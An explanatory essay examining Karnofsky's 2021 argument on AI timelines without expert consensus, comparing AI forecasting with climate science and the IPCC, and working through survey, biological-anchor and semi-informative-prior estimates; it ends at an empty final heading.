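# Climate science, the IPCC and the missing expert field on AI timelines

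## What did Karnofsky argue about AI timelines and experts in 2021?

AI timelines are estimates of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of capability. Forecasters usually state them as the probability of reaching that level by a certain date, such as a 50% chance by 2060. These estimates matter to anyone deciding how soon to prepare for very powerful AI, but it is hard to know whose to trust. A government can ask climate scientists how far the planet may warm, or consult the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses published climate research for governments. In 2021 there was no comparable group to ask when powerful AI might arrive.

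In *AI Timelines*, a blog post of 7 September 2021, Holden Karnofsky asked why there is no robust expert consensus on the subject and what people should do without one. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and had earlier co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities backed by strong evidence. Open Philanthropy is now Coefficient Giving, and Karnofsky has since joined the AI company Anthropic, according to the introduction to 80,000 Hours' July 2025 interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

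### The hypothesis and the numbers

The post belongs to a series in which Karnofsky defends the "most important century" hypothesis. In *The "most important century" blog post series*, a summary on his blog Cold Takes, he argues that the 21st century could be the most important ever for humanity because advanced AI could greatly speed up science and technology. He bases this on an economic feedback loop. On his account, for most of history, more resources supported more people, who had more ideas, which produced more resources. The loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, when population growth levelled off and extra resources made people richer instead of more numerous. AI systems that could do research would restore the loop, since a richer economy could run more of them.

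Karnofsky defines transformative AI as "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". This definition has no measurable threshold, so two observers could agree on every fact about an AI system and still disagree about whether it was transformative. His companion post, *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, narrows the target to systems that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up scientific and technological progress.

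Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He reached these figures by weighing technical reports, and disclosed that his own organisation had produced many of them.

Karnofsky was careful about how much expert support he claimed. He wrote that his estimates contradicted no expert consensus and that outside specialists had reviewed most of the reports, in some cases with significant disagreement. But he acknowledged that no active, robust consensus supported the estimates. The claim that they contradict no consensus is weaker than it may sound, because any forecast, even 1% by 2100, would meet that standard when experts have not reached agreement.

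### Whose expertise?

Karnofsky argued that no field of experts is devoted to these questions, a fact he called scary in itself. The reports he relied on draw on several disciplines, and no single job or credential covers them all. Comparing AI models with animal brains takes neuroscience and the study of animal behaviour as well as AI. Estimating the cost of training a future system means fitting curves to the costs of past ones. Explosive growth is a subject for growth economists and economic historians, and whether earlier predictions of AI were hype is a question for historians. Estimating timelines from only the years and money spent on AI so far takes philosophy and probability.

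He also doubted that the question suited an academic field. Karnofsky thought AI forecasting was closer to practical activities than to the academic work related to them. Political scientists study how governments and constituents interact, while the election model at the website FiveThirtyEight estimates who will win. Economists study why recessions happen, while traders bet on whether a price will rise. Development economists study the causes of poverty, while GiveWell looks for the charity that will help people most per dollar. He could not say what the natural institutional home for AI forecasting would be.

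The two kinds of forecast are more alike in the question than in the methods available for answering it. As Karnofsky points out in the companion post, FiveThirtyEight works from hundreds of polls and a record of how well polls predicted earlier elections. The date of the vote is also known in advance. Karnofsky had no similar set of past forecasts to check against, and he wrote that forecasting transformative AI has to rely more on intuition and guesswork. An election modeller also finds out within months if a method is bad, while someone forecasting a date decades away may not get that correction.

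Karnofsky objected to relying only on AI researchers for forecasts of AI, and compared it to relying on solar energy companies, or oil companies, to forecast carbon emissions and climate change. Such companies have some of the relevant knowledge, but building a technology is different from predicting how it will develop. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours makes the same point in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, its review of forecasts: a specialist in one type of algorithm can publish AI papers without being good at judging trends across the field.

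Karnofsky also complained that the researchers did not seem to be thinking very hard. His evidence came from a 2017 survey of 352 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Respondents gave a median date of about 2061 for when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller group, asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, gave about 2138. These dates should be close together, because machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Respondents also expected the automation of AI research in about 2104, four decades after the date they gave for machines doing every task.

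This is good evidence that the answers depended on the wording. It also weakens the survey as support for Karnofsky's numbers. The answers to the first wording, about 20% by 2036 and 50% by 2060, are in the top row of his table of evidence and closely match his estimates. If respondents had seen only the second wording, they would have seemed to place the event in the next century. Karnofsky partly concedes this when he calls the survey consistent with his view but "potentially not very informative".

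A reader raised a related point in one of the three comments on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *AI Timelines*. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.) The reader cited an article by Brian Tomasik, in which the AI experts with the most experience of commercial software tended to expect powerful AI to arrive gradually rather than suddenly. If so, the forecast depends partly on which experts are chosen. Another commenter cautioned that the data dated from 2014 and that some of those experts had probably changed their minds.

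In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) trace disputes over whether AI will transform society to mostly non-technical disagreements about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, what time frame suits a technological prediction, and what path technologies follow over the long term. They conclude that the debate needs a broader idea of expertise. This supports Karnofsky's refusal to leave the matter to AI researchers, but it offers less support for his hope that a field will eventually develop and settle it. If people disagree because they hold different philosophies of history, several hundred specialists could study the question for years and still disagree.

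### Where climate change comes in

Karnofsky mentions climate in five places in the post:

- In his summary of expert opinion, the need to act against climate change is the example of a claim that a robust consensus does support.
- The remark about solar and oil companies concerns forecasts of emissions and climate change.
- A footnote to his comparison with election models, trading and charity evaluation acknowledges that climate science is an academic field that invests a lot in forecasting.
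- The sceptic he imagines wants to wait for the sort of consensus "that we see for climate change".
- In a thought experiment, greenhouse gas emissions have begun to rise only recently and no climate science exists yet.

Karnofsky doesn't name the IPCC or use the phrase "semi-informed reasoning" in the post. Later readers added both when interpreting it. The closest wording to that phrase in the post is the title of one of the technical reports, *Semi-informative Priors*.

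The footnote matters because it is a counterexample to the view that forecasting lacks the shape of an academic field. In the companion post, Karnofsky explains that climatologists project greenhouse gas emissions and work out temperatures and consequences from those. Someone who only extended the recent temperature record would not predict the same extremes for 2100. He wanted a similar underlying quantity for AI, one that changes regularly enough to project, and suggested the size and cost of AI models. A chart of how impressive AI systems are would not work, because he saw no way to define its vertical axis without fierce dispute among experts.

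### The case for waiting

Karnofsky expected most readers to resist whatever he argued, and he wrote out their reaction in five steps:

1. The whole idea is too wild.
2. A claim to live in the most important century resembles self-delusion.
3. Karnofsky says that the times are unusual and the burden of proof therefore lower, but the reader does not feel able to assess that claim, his claims about AI or anything else on such wild topics.
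4. Few people engage with the arguments, and the discussion is small, homogeneous and insular. It looks like a story that clever people tell themselves about their place in history.
5. So the reader should wait until hundreds or thousands of experts have criticised one another's work in a mature field and reached a consensus like the one on climate change.

Karnofsky had sometimes felt all of this himself, and he agreed that the discussion was too small and insular. In the Cold Takes summary, he credits most of the series' ideas to years of discussion with others, particularly in the effective altruism and rationalist communities (rationalists are a largely online circle concerned with reasoning well), and to Open Philanthropy's own researchers. He rejected only the fifth step, which is a rule about when to act. A person can reject that rule and still accept the first four steps as grounds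 for doubting a claim. Karnofsky gave three reasons for rejecting the rule.

### No time to wait

The first reason is that transformative AI might arrive before a field of experts on it exists. Karnofsky feared a slower, higher-stakes version of the COVID-19 pandemic, in which the best available analysis pointed to something large but the situation fitted no pattern institutions were used to handling. In the climate thought experiment, emissions have started rising only recently and nobody has yet founded climate science. Waiting decades for the science before trying to cut emissions would be a very bad idea. He considered AI's rise similarly recent because, although AI research dates from 1956, models had come within range of the size of insect brains only in the decade or so before he wrote.

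Both comparisons are persuasive because readers already know that emissions warm the planet and that the virus spread, but the sceptic disputes the corresponding claim about AI. A fair set of comparisons would also include alarming trends that faded.

Still, the argument does not depend on Karnofsky's estimate of a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060. Let *p* be the probability that transformative AI arrives before a mature field could form, *L* the loss that early preparation would avert in that case, and *C* the downside of preparing. Early action is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, so if *L* is as large as Karnofsky believes, *p* can be modest. The most conservative forecast in his table, based only on how long people have tried to build such AI and how much they have invested, gave 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. The argument still needs evidence that the probability is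 more than negligible, and that evidence has to come from the reports. A sceptic who distrusts the reports therefore has no reason to accept the argument. *C* is also uncertain. Karnofsky admits in the series summary that many things people could do might make matters worse.

He defended the probability more directly in an email to the economist Tyler Cowen, which Cowen published on Marginal Revolution as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022). Karnofsky did not see how anyone could go much below one third for this century, and he called specific arguments for a date after 2100 "reasonably close to nonexistent". But if few people had studied the question, as he had complained in 2021, few such arguments would exist in any case. One third is also well above the 20% in his most conservative report, though he treated that report as a check on the burden of proof more than as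 a forecast. He also made another comparison with climate science, writing that climatologists argue over details that would bewilder a newcomer and that nobody should dismiss their broad conclusions for that reason. That is true, but climatologists have an established field behind those conclusions, which AI forecasters lacked by his own account.

80,000 Hours offers a simpler version of the case for acting under disagreement. If 30% of experts say that an aeroplane will explode and 70% say that it won't, the lack of consensus is no reason to do nothing. That seems right, and it shows that precaution doesn't require unanimity. But the example depends on there being experts on aeroplanes, and a sceptic at the fourth step doubts that anyone has earned equivalent standing on AI timelines.

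### Publicity as a search for errors

Karnofsky's second reason rests on Cunningham's Law, the adage that posting a wrong answer is the best way to get a right one. He and his colleagues first took their ideas to AI researchers and economists, but the ideas were too vague for anyone to refute. So they wrote the technical reports, published them and commissioned outside reviews. He judged that the hypothesis had survived, and he came to believe it more strongly. He allowed that people with devastating counterarguments might have found it too silly to bother with, but he reasoned that they would scrutinise it more if it became better known, more widely accepted and more influential.

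The Forum offers a small and discouraging test of this. None of the three comments on *AI Timelines* disputes its argument. The page also lists 15 other items that link to the post, including Japanese and Italian translations, but only one, *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, has a title that indicates criticism of it. In that 2022 review, Simon and Vasco found the forecasts reasonable but warned that publicising short timelines might lead developers to race and neglect safety. One forum is a poor sample, though, and Cowen's exchange with Karnofsky shows that the series reached at least one prominent doubter outside it.

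One reason to expect this imbalance is that people who find a hypothesis persuasive have a motive to write about it, translate it or change career because of it, while those who find it vague or far-fetched will mostly do something else. Their silence can then be mistaken for a lack of good objections. Publicizing a hypothesis would be a better way to find its errors if critics had some reward for taking part, as Open Philanthropy's commissioned reviewers presumably did. Karnofsky also conflated knowing about a hypothesis with accepting it, when scrutiny requires only the former.

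Accepting that AI will transform society may itself do harm. According to Fisher and Severini, this belief creates pressure to get there first, so it can help bring about what it predicts. In 1993, the science fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge had already listed the desire for competitive advantage among the forces leading to superhuman machines. If the belief is wrong, it might still set off a race that does harm before the error is corrected.

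Karnofsky asked people whose only reservation was the missing consensus how any true hypothesis could move from the fringe to acceptance if everyone ignored hypotheses that lacked one. This is a good argument against ignoring such ideas altogether, but a weaker one against a division of labour in which some people investigate a fringe claim while the rest withhold judgement.

### What a strict standard would miss

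The third reason concerns standards of evidence in general. At GiveWell, people used to tell Karnofsky that he could not demand randomised trials of everything, because some of the best opportunities to do good are less obvious and a strict standard would exclude them. He came to agree. He argued that people should ask when their way of reasoning would fail them, and whether those are the situations where they would most want it to succeed. In his view, anyone who always insists on a robust consensus will almost certainly not be among the first to act on a tremendously important problem. He was willing to accept some risk of deluding himself to avoid that.

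But anyone making an extreme claim with high stakes could use the same reasoning. Fisher and Severini give the early example of the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 based a "Law of Acceleration" on the doubling rate of coal extraction. He later extended the law to human thought, and he predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or before. A conscientious reader of the time might have looked for a decisive flaw and not found one. Karnofsky asks people to investigate as far as is reasonable or practical for them, which for most people is not very far. If a layman finds no error in several hundred pages of technical argument, that is weak evidence that there isn't one.

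The GiveWell analogy is also imperfect. A donor who backs an unproven charity can look at the results after a few years and stop giving, but it will be a long time before anyone can check a forecast for 2060.

Karnofsky wanted the missing consensus to make people dig harder, look for a bias towards inflating their own importance, and research the most questionable parts of the argument before they accepted anything. With those conditions, the third reason supports paying attention to an extreme claim but not believing it. It also doesn't help readers choose among the many such claims, so they still have to examine the evidence for each one. Fisher and Severini think the burden of evidence is formidable for those who hold that an AI transformation is bound to happen. Karnofsky only partly escapes that burden by speaking in probabilities. His uncertainty is mainly about the date, because in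 the companion post he calls systems able to automate research "in a sense 'inevitable'", provided that society and computing continue to advance.

How much this matters depends on what acting on the hypothesis involves. In the thought experiment, it meant cutting emissions, which is expensive. Karnofsky's advice in the Cold Takes summary is much milder. He suggests that people convinced by the series take whatever "robustly good actions" they can and put themselves in a better position to act later, rather than rush to do something. A person could reasonably follow that advice even if they thought the hypothesis was far less probable than Karnofsky does, and still want stronger evidence before supporting anything expensive or hard to reverse.

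## What does climate science have that AI forecasting lacks?

The sceptic in Karnofsky's post wanted to wait for a consensus like the one on climate change. That consensus rests on findings from climate science, a field with roots in the 19th century. The IPCC was founded only in 1988 and assesses existing research rather than doing its own. In 2021 AI forecasting had no such panel and very little research for one to assess.

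### The field came before the panel

Scientists in the 19th century had identified the main natural influences on climate and suggested that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels might change it, as Chen, Rojas and colleagues recount in *Framing, Context and Methods*, the opening chapter of the IPCC's 2021 report on physical science. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences asked a small group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney to check the climate models of the day. The group searched for an overlooked physical effect that would make the predicted warming negligible and found none.

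Scientists agreed on the physics before they agreed on what to do. Experts who met at Villach, Austria, in 1980 thought it premature to plan for controlling carbon dioxide. At a second Villach meeting, in 1985, participants urged governments to start considering policy. By then researchers had added up the effects of other greenhouse gases, such as methane, and found that all the gases together could have the same effect as doubled carbon dioxide as early as the 2030s. In 1988, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC.

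In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC did not expect anyone to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally for a decade or more. In its second, in 1995, it concluded that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". The panel did not call the warming itself unequivocal until 2007, or the human influence unequivocal until 2021, which was 42 years after the Charney report.

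Governments agreed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992, three years before the "discernible" finding, although binding cuts for developed countries came only with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. The sceptic's rule is therefore stricter than the one governments followed on climate. But the governments of 1992 had a mature field to consult, even though it had not yet settled the question of human influence.

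### How the IPCC produces an assessment

Governments first approve a report's outline. Member governments, observer organisations and members of the IPCC's elected leadership (the Bureau) then nominate experts as authors. The IPCC (2025) set out this procedure when it approved the outline of a report on carbon dioxide removal. Bommasani (2025) writes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that the Bureau selects authors for their expertise and for a balance of regions, genders, institutions and disciplines. The authors join one of three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and adaptation to it, and ways of limiting it (mitigation).

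The authors assess the published research and write a draft, which outside experts review. Experts and governments then review a second draft. According to USAA-IPCC's *Engage*, a web page by an alliance of US universities, reviewers had from 9 October to 4 December 2026 to comment on the first draft about impacts, and have from 16 November to 2 February 2027 to comment on the first draft about mitigation. Authors must respond to every comment, and the 2021 physical science report received more than 78,000.

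IPCC authors argue over findings until they agree, without taking a vote. Where they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in a fixed vocabulary. In the IPCC's 2021 *Summary for Policymakers*, "virtually certain" means a probability of 99–100%, "very likely" 90–100%, "likely" 66–100%, "about as likely as not" 33–66% and "unlikely" 0–33%. A separate confidence scale, from very low to very high, reflects the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence.

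In the IPCC's terms, Karnofsky's forecasts would make transformative AI "unlikely" by 2036, "about as likely as not" by 2060 and only just "likely" by 2100. Authors following IPCC rules would also have to state their confidence in these forecasts, and with so few studies and so much disagreement, they would struggle to justify anything higher than "low".

Finally, government delegates approve the summary line by line, which makes it awkward for governments to disown it later. Delegates can soften or delete true statements, but scientists attend and can veto any wording that contradicts the underlying chapters. When governments approved the mitigation summary in 2014, they removed charts that grouped emissions by countries' income, though the charts stayed in the full report.

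### Climate sensitivity, from Charney to 2021

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled and stayed at that level. Charney's group had results from two teams of modellers, one near 2°C and the other near 4°C. By the usual account, the group widened that range by half a degree at each end, to 1.5–4.5°C.

| Assessment | Range | Best estimate |
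|---|---|---|
| Charney report, 1979 | 1.5–4.5°C | 3°C |
| IPCC Fourth Assessment Report, 2007 | 2–4.5°C | 3°C |
| IPCC Fifth Assessment Report, 2013 | 1.5–4.5°C | none |
| IPCC Sixth Assessment Report, 2021 | 2.5–4°C | 3°C |

The range was as wide after 34 years of research as at the start, then halved in a single assessment cycle. The 2021 *Summary for Policymakers* attributes this to better knowledge of climate processes, evidence about ancient climates, and how the climate has responded so far to the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap.

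The IPCC narrowed its estimate of climate sensitivity by using evidence other than computer models. The newest models disagreed about sensitivity more than the previous generation had, and their average was higher because they simulated a stronger amplifying effect from clouds. The IPCC used the other evidence to rule out some of the models' results, which a field with only one method could not have done.

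The narrower range makes a practical difference. Each doubling causes roughly the same warming, so the eventual warming from a rise in carbon dioxide is the sensitivity multiplied by the number of doublings. By 2019, the concentration was 47% higher than in 1750. This is log₂(1.47), or about 0.56 of a doubling. Charney's range implies eventual warming of 0.8–2.5°C from that carbon dioxide alone, and the 2021 range implies 1.4–2.2°C. (These figures leave out other gases and the cooling effect of particles in the air.)

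### Old projections against observed warming

Climate modellers have also been forecasting long enough for others to check the results. *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections from models published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. A projection can fail because the modeller got the physics or future emissions wrong, so the researchers compared projected and observed warming both over time and relative to the change in forcing, which is the extra heating from greenhouse gases and other influences.

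Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observations on the simple comparison, and 14 were once the researchers allowed for errors in forcing. The middle scenario of a well-known 1988 projection by James Hansen and colleagues overestimated warming by about 50%. Most of the error came from overestimating future levels of methane and of the ozone-damaging gases whose production governments had begun to restrict.

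The earliest projections are the most impressive, because temperatures had risen little in the decades before 1970 and anyone who extended that trend would have missed the warming that followed. The blog RealClimate (2019) argued that the result should raise confidence that models are right for mostly the right reasons. That seems fair, but the 17 projections are not independent tests, because they all concern one planet and come from models that share much of their physics. Chen and colleagues also judge past projections to be broadly consistent with later observations, a finding they rate as "limited evidence, high agreement".

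### What AI forecasters have to work with

Climate scientists share a measure, the average surface temperature. Some AI forecasters predict transformative AI, others human-level AI or the automation of every job, and in the 2017 survey of AI researchers, a change of wording shifted the median answer by more than 70 years.

Climate scientists also have thermometer records from 1850 onwards and ice cores that go back 800,000 years, and most of these data are public. AI companies hold much of the information a forecaster would want, including the details of how they train their models. Bommasani notes that there is very little evidence even about how people use foundation models, the large, general-purpose models behind chatbots.

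The lack of a theory is probably the hardest of these problems to fix. Physicists can calculate how much extra heat a doubling of carbon dioxide traps, so they mainly disagree about how clouds and other parts of the climate respond. AI researchers have "scaling laws", which are curves fitted to past results that relate the computing power and data used in training to how accurately a model predicts text. There is no accepted theory for predicting from that accuracy whether a model can, say, run a research project without human help.

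Researchers who estimate the risks from AI have similar trouble. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the state of the art. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but general-purpose AI systems operate in settings that nobody can specify in advance. The paper distinguishes missing data from unresolved disagreements about concepts. It is about harm rather than dates, but forecasting timelines involves both problems, and only the missing data would be fixed if companies published more.

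Some of these gaps could close. A field could agree on a definition, as climate scientists did when they made doubled carbon dioxide their standard test, and some inputs to AI, such as spending and chips, can already be measured. Charney's group gave later researchers a number to improve on, even though it had only two sets of model results and a range as wide as its best estimate. A rough AI forecast could be useful in the same way, although Karnofsky doubted that AI forecasting suits an academic field at all.

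### Warming under given emissions

The IPCC projects how much the world will warm if emissions follow a particular scenario, whereas people want an unconditional forecast for AI. The choice of scenario affects projected warming more than the remaining uncertainty about the physics does. For 2081–2100, Allan and colleagues put very likely warming above the 1850–1900 level at 1.0–1.8°C with very low emissions, 2.1–3.5°C with intermediate emissions and 3.3–5.7°C with very high emissions.

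The IPCC did not estimate how probable each scenario is. The summary excludes "the feasibility or likelihood of individual scenarios" from the assessment, and Chen and colleagues write that "no likelihood is attached to the scenarios". They do mention a debate about whether the highest emissions are plausible, and refer readers to the mitigation report for feasibility.

A date for transformative AI also depends on choices that people have yet to make, about how much to invest and what to regulate. If *s* stands for one possible path of investment and policy, the chance of transformative AI by year *t* is:

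P(AI by *t*) = Σ P(*s*) × P(AI by *t*, given *s*)

The IPCC projects warming under particular emissions scenarios, without estimating how likely each scenario is. Karnofsky's estimate of a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060 covers all scenarios, so it includes the kind of judgement about politics and investment that climate scientists decline to make. Suppose a forecaster thinks transformative AI has a 60% chance of arriving by some date if investment keeps growing and a 20% chance if governments impose strict limits. The overall forecast could be anywhere between those figures, depending on how likely the limits are, so two forecasters might agree completely about the technology and still publish very different numbers.

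Separating the two terms would make such disagreements easier to understand, but it is harder to do for AI. The IPCC's scenarios deliberately leave out the effects of climate change on the economy, which is a workable simplification. An AI scenario could not leave out the effects of AI in the same way, because better systems attract investment and help with research. This feedback is central to Karnofsky's argument.

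Conditional projections are also easy to misrepresent. In May 2026, President Trump claimed that the UN's top climate committee had admitted that RCP8.5, a scenario with very high emissions, was wrong. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, called this false, although researchers had judged the scenario implausible in an update. According to the Associated Press's *FACT FOCUS* (2026), scientists said that the change partly reflected the growth of clean energy and that unlikely scenarios are still worth studying. The public may well mistake a scenario that people avoided by changing course for a failed prediction. A forecast of early AI would be open to the same mistake if it led governments to slow development.

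### Criticisms of the IPCC, and its position in 2026

The IPCC is slow. Climate Analytics (2025), a research institute, estimates that the current assessment cycle will take around six and a half years under the proposed timetable, about the same as the previous two. The IPCC publishes special reports in between, such as the 2018 report on warming of 1.5°C, and delay matters less in a field whose best estimate of climate sensitivity is the same as in 1979. Delay would matter a great deal for AI, where a cycle of that length ending in December 2026 would have begun in mid-2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

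Critics also think that the search for agreement favours central estimates over extreme ones. In 2013, the historian of science Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". For example, the IPCC's 2007 projection of 18–59 cm of sea-level rise this century left out faster ice flow because scientists could not yet model it. The panel partly answered this criticism in 2021, when it paid more attention to unlikely outcomes with severe effects and said it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 m by 2100 under very high emissions. The same tendency would matter for AI, because the argument for preparing early depends on a modest chance that advanced AI arrives early, and experts who need to agree may be tempted to leave that chance out.

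Political pressure is now the most serious problem. The scientists' veto protects the content of a report, but governments decide the timetable and provide the money. In Addis Ababa in October 2026, governments failed for the sixth time running to agree when to publish the next three working group reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Many want all three in time for the 2028 "global stocktake", a formal review of progress under the Paris Agreement. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among those that want the reports on impacts and mitigation to come later.

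Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, points out that the IPCC selected the authors only in August 2025, so an earlier deadline would leave them less than three years, and describes the later dates as a reasonable pace that avoids politicising the science. The four options ranged from finishing in September 2028 to finishing in July 2029. But a Pacific island state's climate envoy called the delay a "travesty" and said that people there need the science to save lives.

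A presidential memorandum of 7 January 2026 set out the United States' withdrawal from the IPCC and defined leaving a UN body as ending participation or funding, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the US exit. American scientists can still take part, because universities in USAA-IPCC have observer status and nominate experts directly.

The Addis Ababa meeting also ended without a budget. *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) describes an open letter in which people writing the coming reports warned about funding and the timetable. *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (Carbon Brief, 2026) reports that governments agreed a budget for 2027 at a resumed online session that ended on 4 December, but put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. Robert Vautard, co-chair of the physical science group, said that work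 could continue only "under very difficult conditions". The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had said in April that publishing all the reports by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026, so at least one of them now looks likely to miss the stocktake.

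## How are AI timelines estimated without a consensus, and has a field formed since?

AI forecasters have no theory comparable to the physics of carbon dioxide, so they have surveyed researchers, compared machines with brains, or reasoned from how long people have already been trying to build advanced AI. Karnofsky's 2021 table collected each approach's probabilities for particular dates.

| Source | By 2036 | Mid-century | By 2100 |
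|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% by 2060 | about 70% |
| Biological anchors | more than 10% | about 50% by 2055 | about 80% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% by 2060 | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own estimate | more than 10% | about 50% by 2060 | about two thirds |

The sources don't all forecast the same event. Karnofsky treated each as describing something at least as capable as the research-automating AI he had in mind, so if anything their figures should be too low for his purposes.

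### Surveys of researchers

The first row comes from the 2017 survey, in which a reworded question gave a much later date. Later surveys in the series have the same problem. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review the methods for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. (Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed and checked it.) They report that the 2023 survey put the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task at 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The median for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116, which is still 69 years later than the date for tasks.

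The published dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers, then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report starts with an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs. Cotra used the costs of training past AI systems to estimate what it would cost to train a model of that size to do the hardest tasks that people do. She then projected when someone could afford it as computing gets cheaper and budgets grow.

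Her best guess was an 18% chance by 2036 and a median date of about 2050, but she thought anything from 2% to 45% by 2036 could be defensible. She considered medians from about 2040 to about 2090 plausible. The method assumes that a brain-sized model with enough training could do what people do, which is much of what sceptics dispute. Two months after *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky published a post whose title described biological anchors as "bounding, not pinpointing" the date.

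### Davidson's calculation

A prior is the probability someone gives to an event before looking at the detailed evidence. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines a person isolated since 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost, and asks what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036.

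Davidson began with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But it assumes a 50% chance of success in the first year, and it implies that researchers in 1956 had a 91% chance of succeeding within a decade. Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a much smaller number.

Let *p* be the chance of success in the first year, *n* the number of years of failure so far and *m* the number of years ahead. After *n* failures, the chance of success in the next year falls to 1/(1/*p* + *n*). To find the chance of failing in all of the next *m* years, multiply the yearly chances of failure together. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves:

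P(AGI within *m* years) = *m* / (1/*p* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Davidson's central value for *p* was 1/300, which amounts to an even chance of success in roughly the first 300 years. After 64 years of failure by the end of 2020, the formula puts the chance of success in the 16 years to the end of 2036 at 16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1) = 16/379, or about 4%, the figure in his report.

The value of *p* matters most, and he had little to base it on. He drew on several comparisons, including how long other ambitious technologies had taken, and called all of these arguments "fairly weak". His preferred range for *p*, from 1/1000 to 1/100, gives a probability of 1% to 9% by 2036.

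Counting calendar years also gives 1960 and 2020 equal weight, although far more people were working on AI in 2020. So Davidson tried counting each fixed percentage increase in total research effort as one attempt. This raised the central estimate to 8%, and using the computing power behind the largest systems instead raised it to 15%. Both inputs were growing so fast that he expected unusually many attempts in the 16 years to 2036. For example, if those years held as many attempts as 40 average years, *m* would be 40 and the formula would give 40/403, or about 10%.

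Davidson gave each of the three versions a weight of 30% and assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. The weighted sum of 4%, 8% and 15% is about 8%, the figure in Karnofsky's table. Davidson set the weights by intuition, and other inputs he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%.

By design, the method doesn't account for how close researchers seem to be to AGI. At the end of 2026, with *n* at 70 and *m* at 10, the calendar-year version gives a probability of 10/379, or less than 3%, for AGI by 2036. The formula counts the past six years as six more failures, regardless of what AI systems learned to do. It is useful for answering someone who thinks AGI this century is too strange to consider, but it is a poor guide for anyone who has been following the technology.

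### How Karnofsky combined the sources

In their 2022 red-team review (a deliberate attempt to find faults), Simon and Vasco concluded that Karnofsky had read his sources accurately and that his estimates were consistent with them. They also noted that six of the nine pieces in his table came from Open Philanthropy, and that he never said how much weight he gave each piece.

A simple average of the three sources gives just under 40% by 2060 and 57% by 2100. Karnofsky's figures are about 50% and 67%, so he must have given Davidson's prior less weight than the other two sources, and almost none in his 2060 figure. This is defensible because he used the prior mainly as a check on the burden of proof, but a reader who trusts it more would reach a noticeably later date.

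The reviewers worried that forecasts of short timelines could speed up a race, but they thought Karnofsky's forecasts were more likely to slow one down, partly because some well-known forecasters expected AGI sooner than he did.

### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. A forecaster can support a probability by counting similar past events or by deriving it from a tested theory. Narayanan and Kapoor thought neither was possible for extinction by AI, and that the estimates were therefore only personal judgements expressed as numbers.

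That argument was about extinction, but much of it also applies to AI timelines. Davidson had to choose which past technologies resemble AGI, and Cotra's theory rests on an untested comparison with the brain. However, nobody can build a track record on human extinction, whereas a forecaster who predicts AGI in 2040 can also predict what AI will be able to do next year, and others can check that.

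Sarma and colleagues offer the different defence that governments could prepare for early AGI without first agreeing on how likely it is, as military planners do for a crisis over Taiwan. This is a large concession, because it treats the forecast as a scenario to plan for and makes the exact probability much less important. The RAND team also concede that a 20% chance of some event gives an official little help in judging whether a given policy would change it.

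*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) is about what happens after a technical advance. Sarma and colleagues cite it for the view that general-purpose technologies have taken decades to transform economies, in which case even an accurate forecast of AI's abilities could mislead a government about when society will change. People who expect faster change reply that sufficiently capable AI could remove the obstacles to its own adoption. The evidence so far fits the slower view. In October 2026, Todd found no large effects on GDP or employment (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). But electricity took decades to raise productivity, so the absence of an effect this early is weak evidence of how large it will eventually be.

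### Who forecasts AI now

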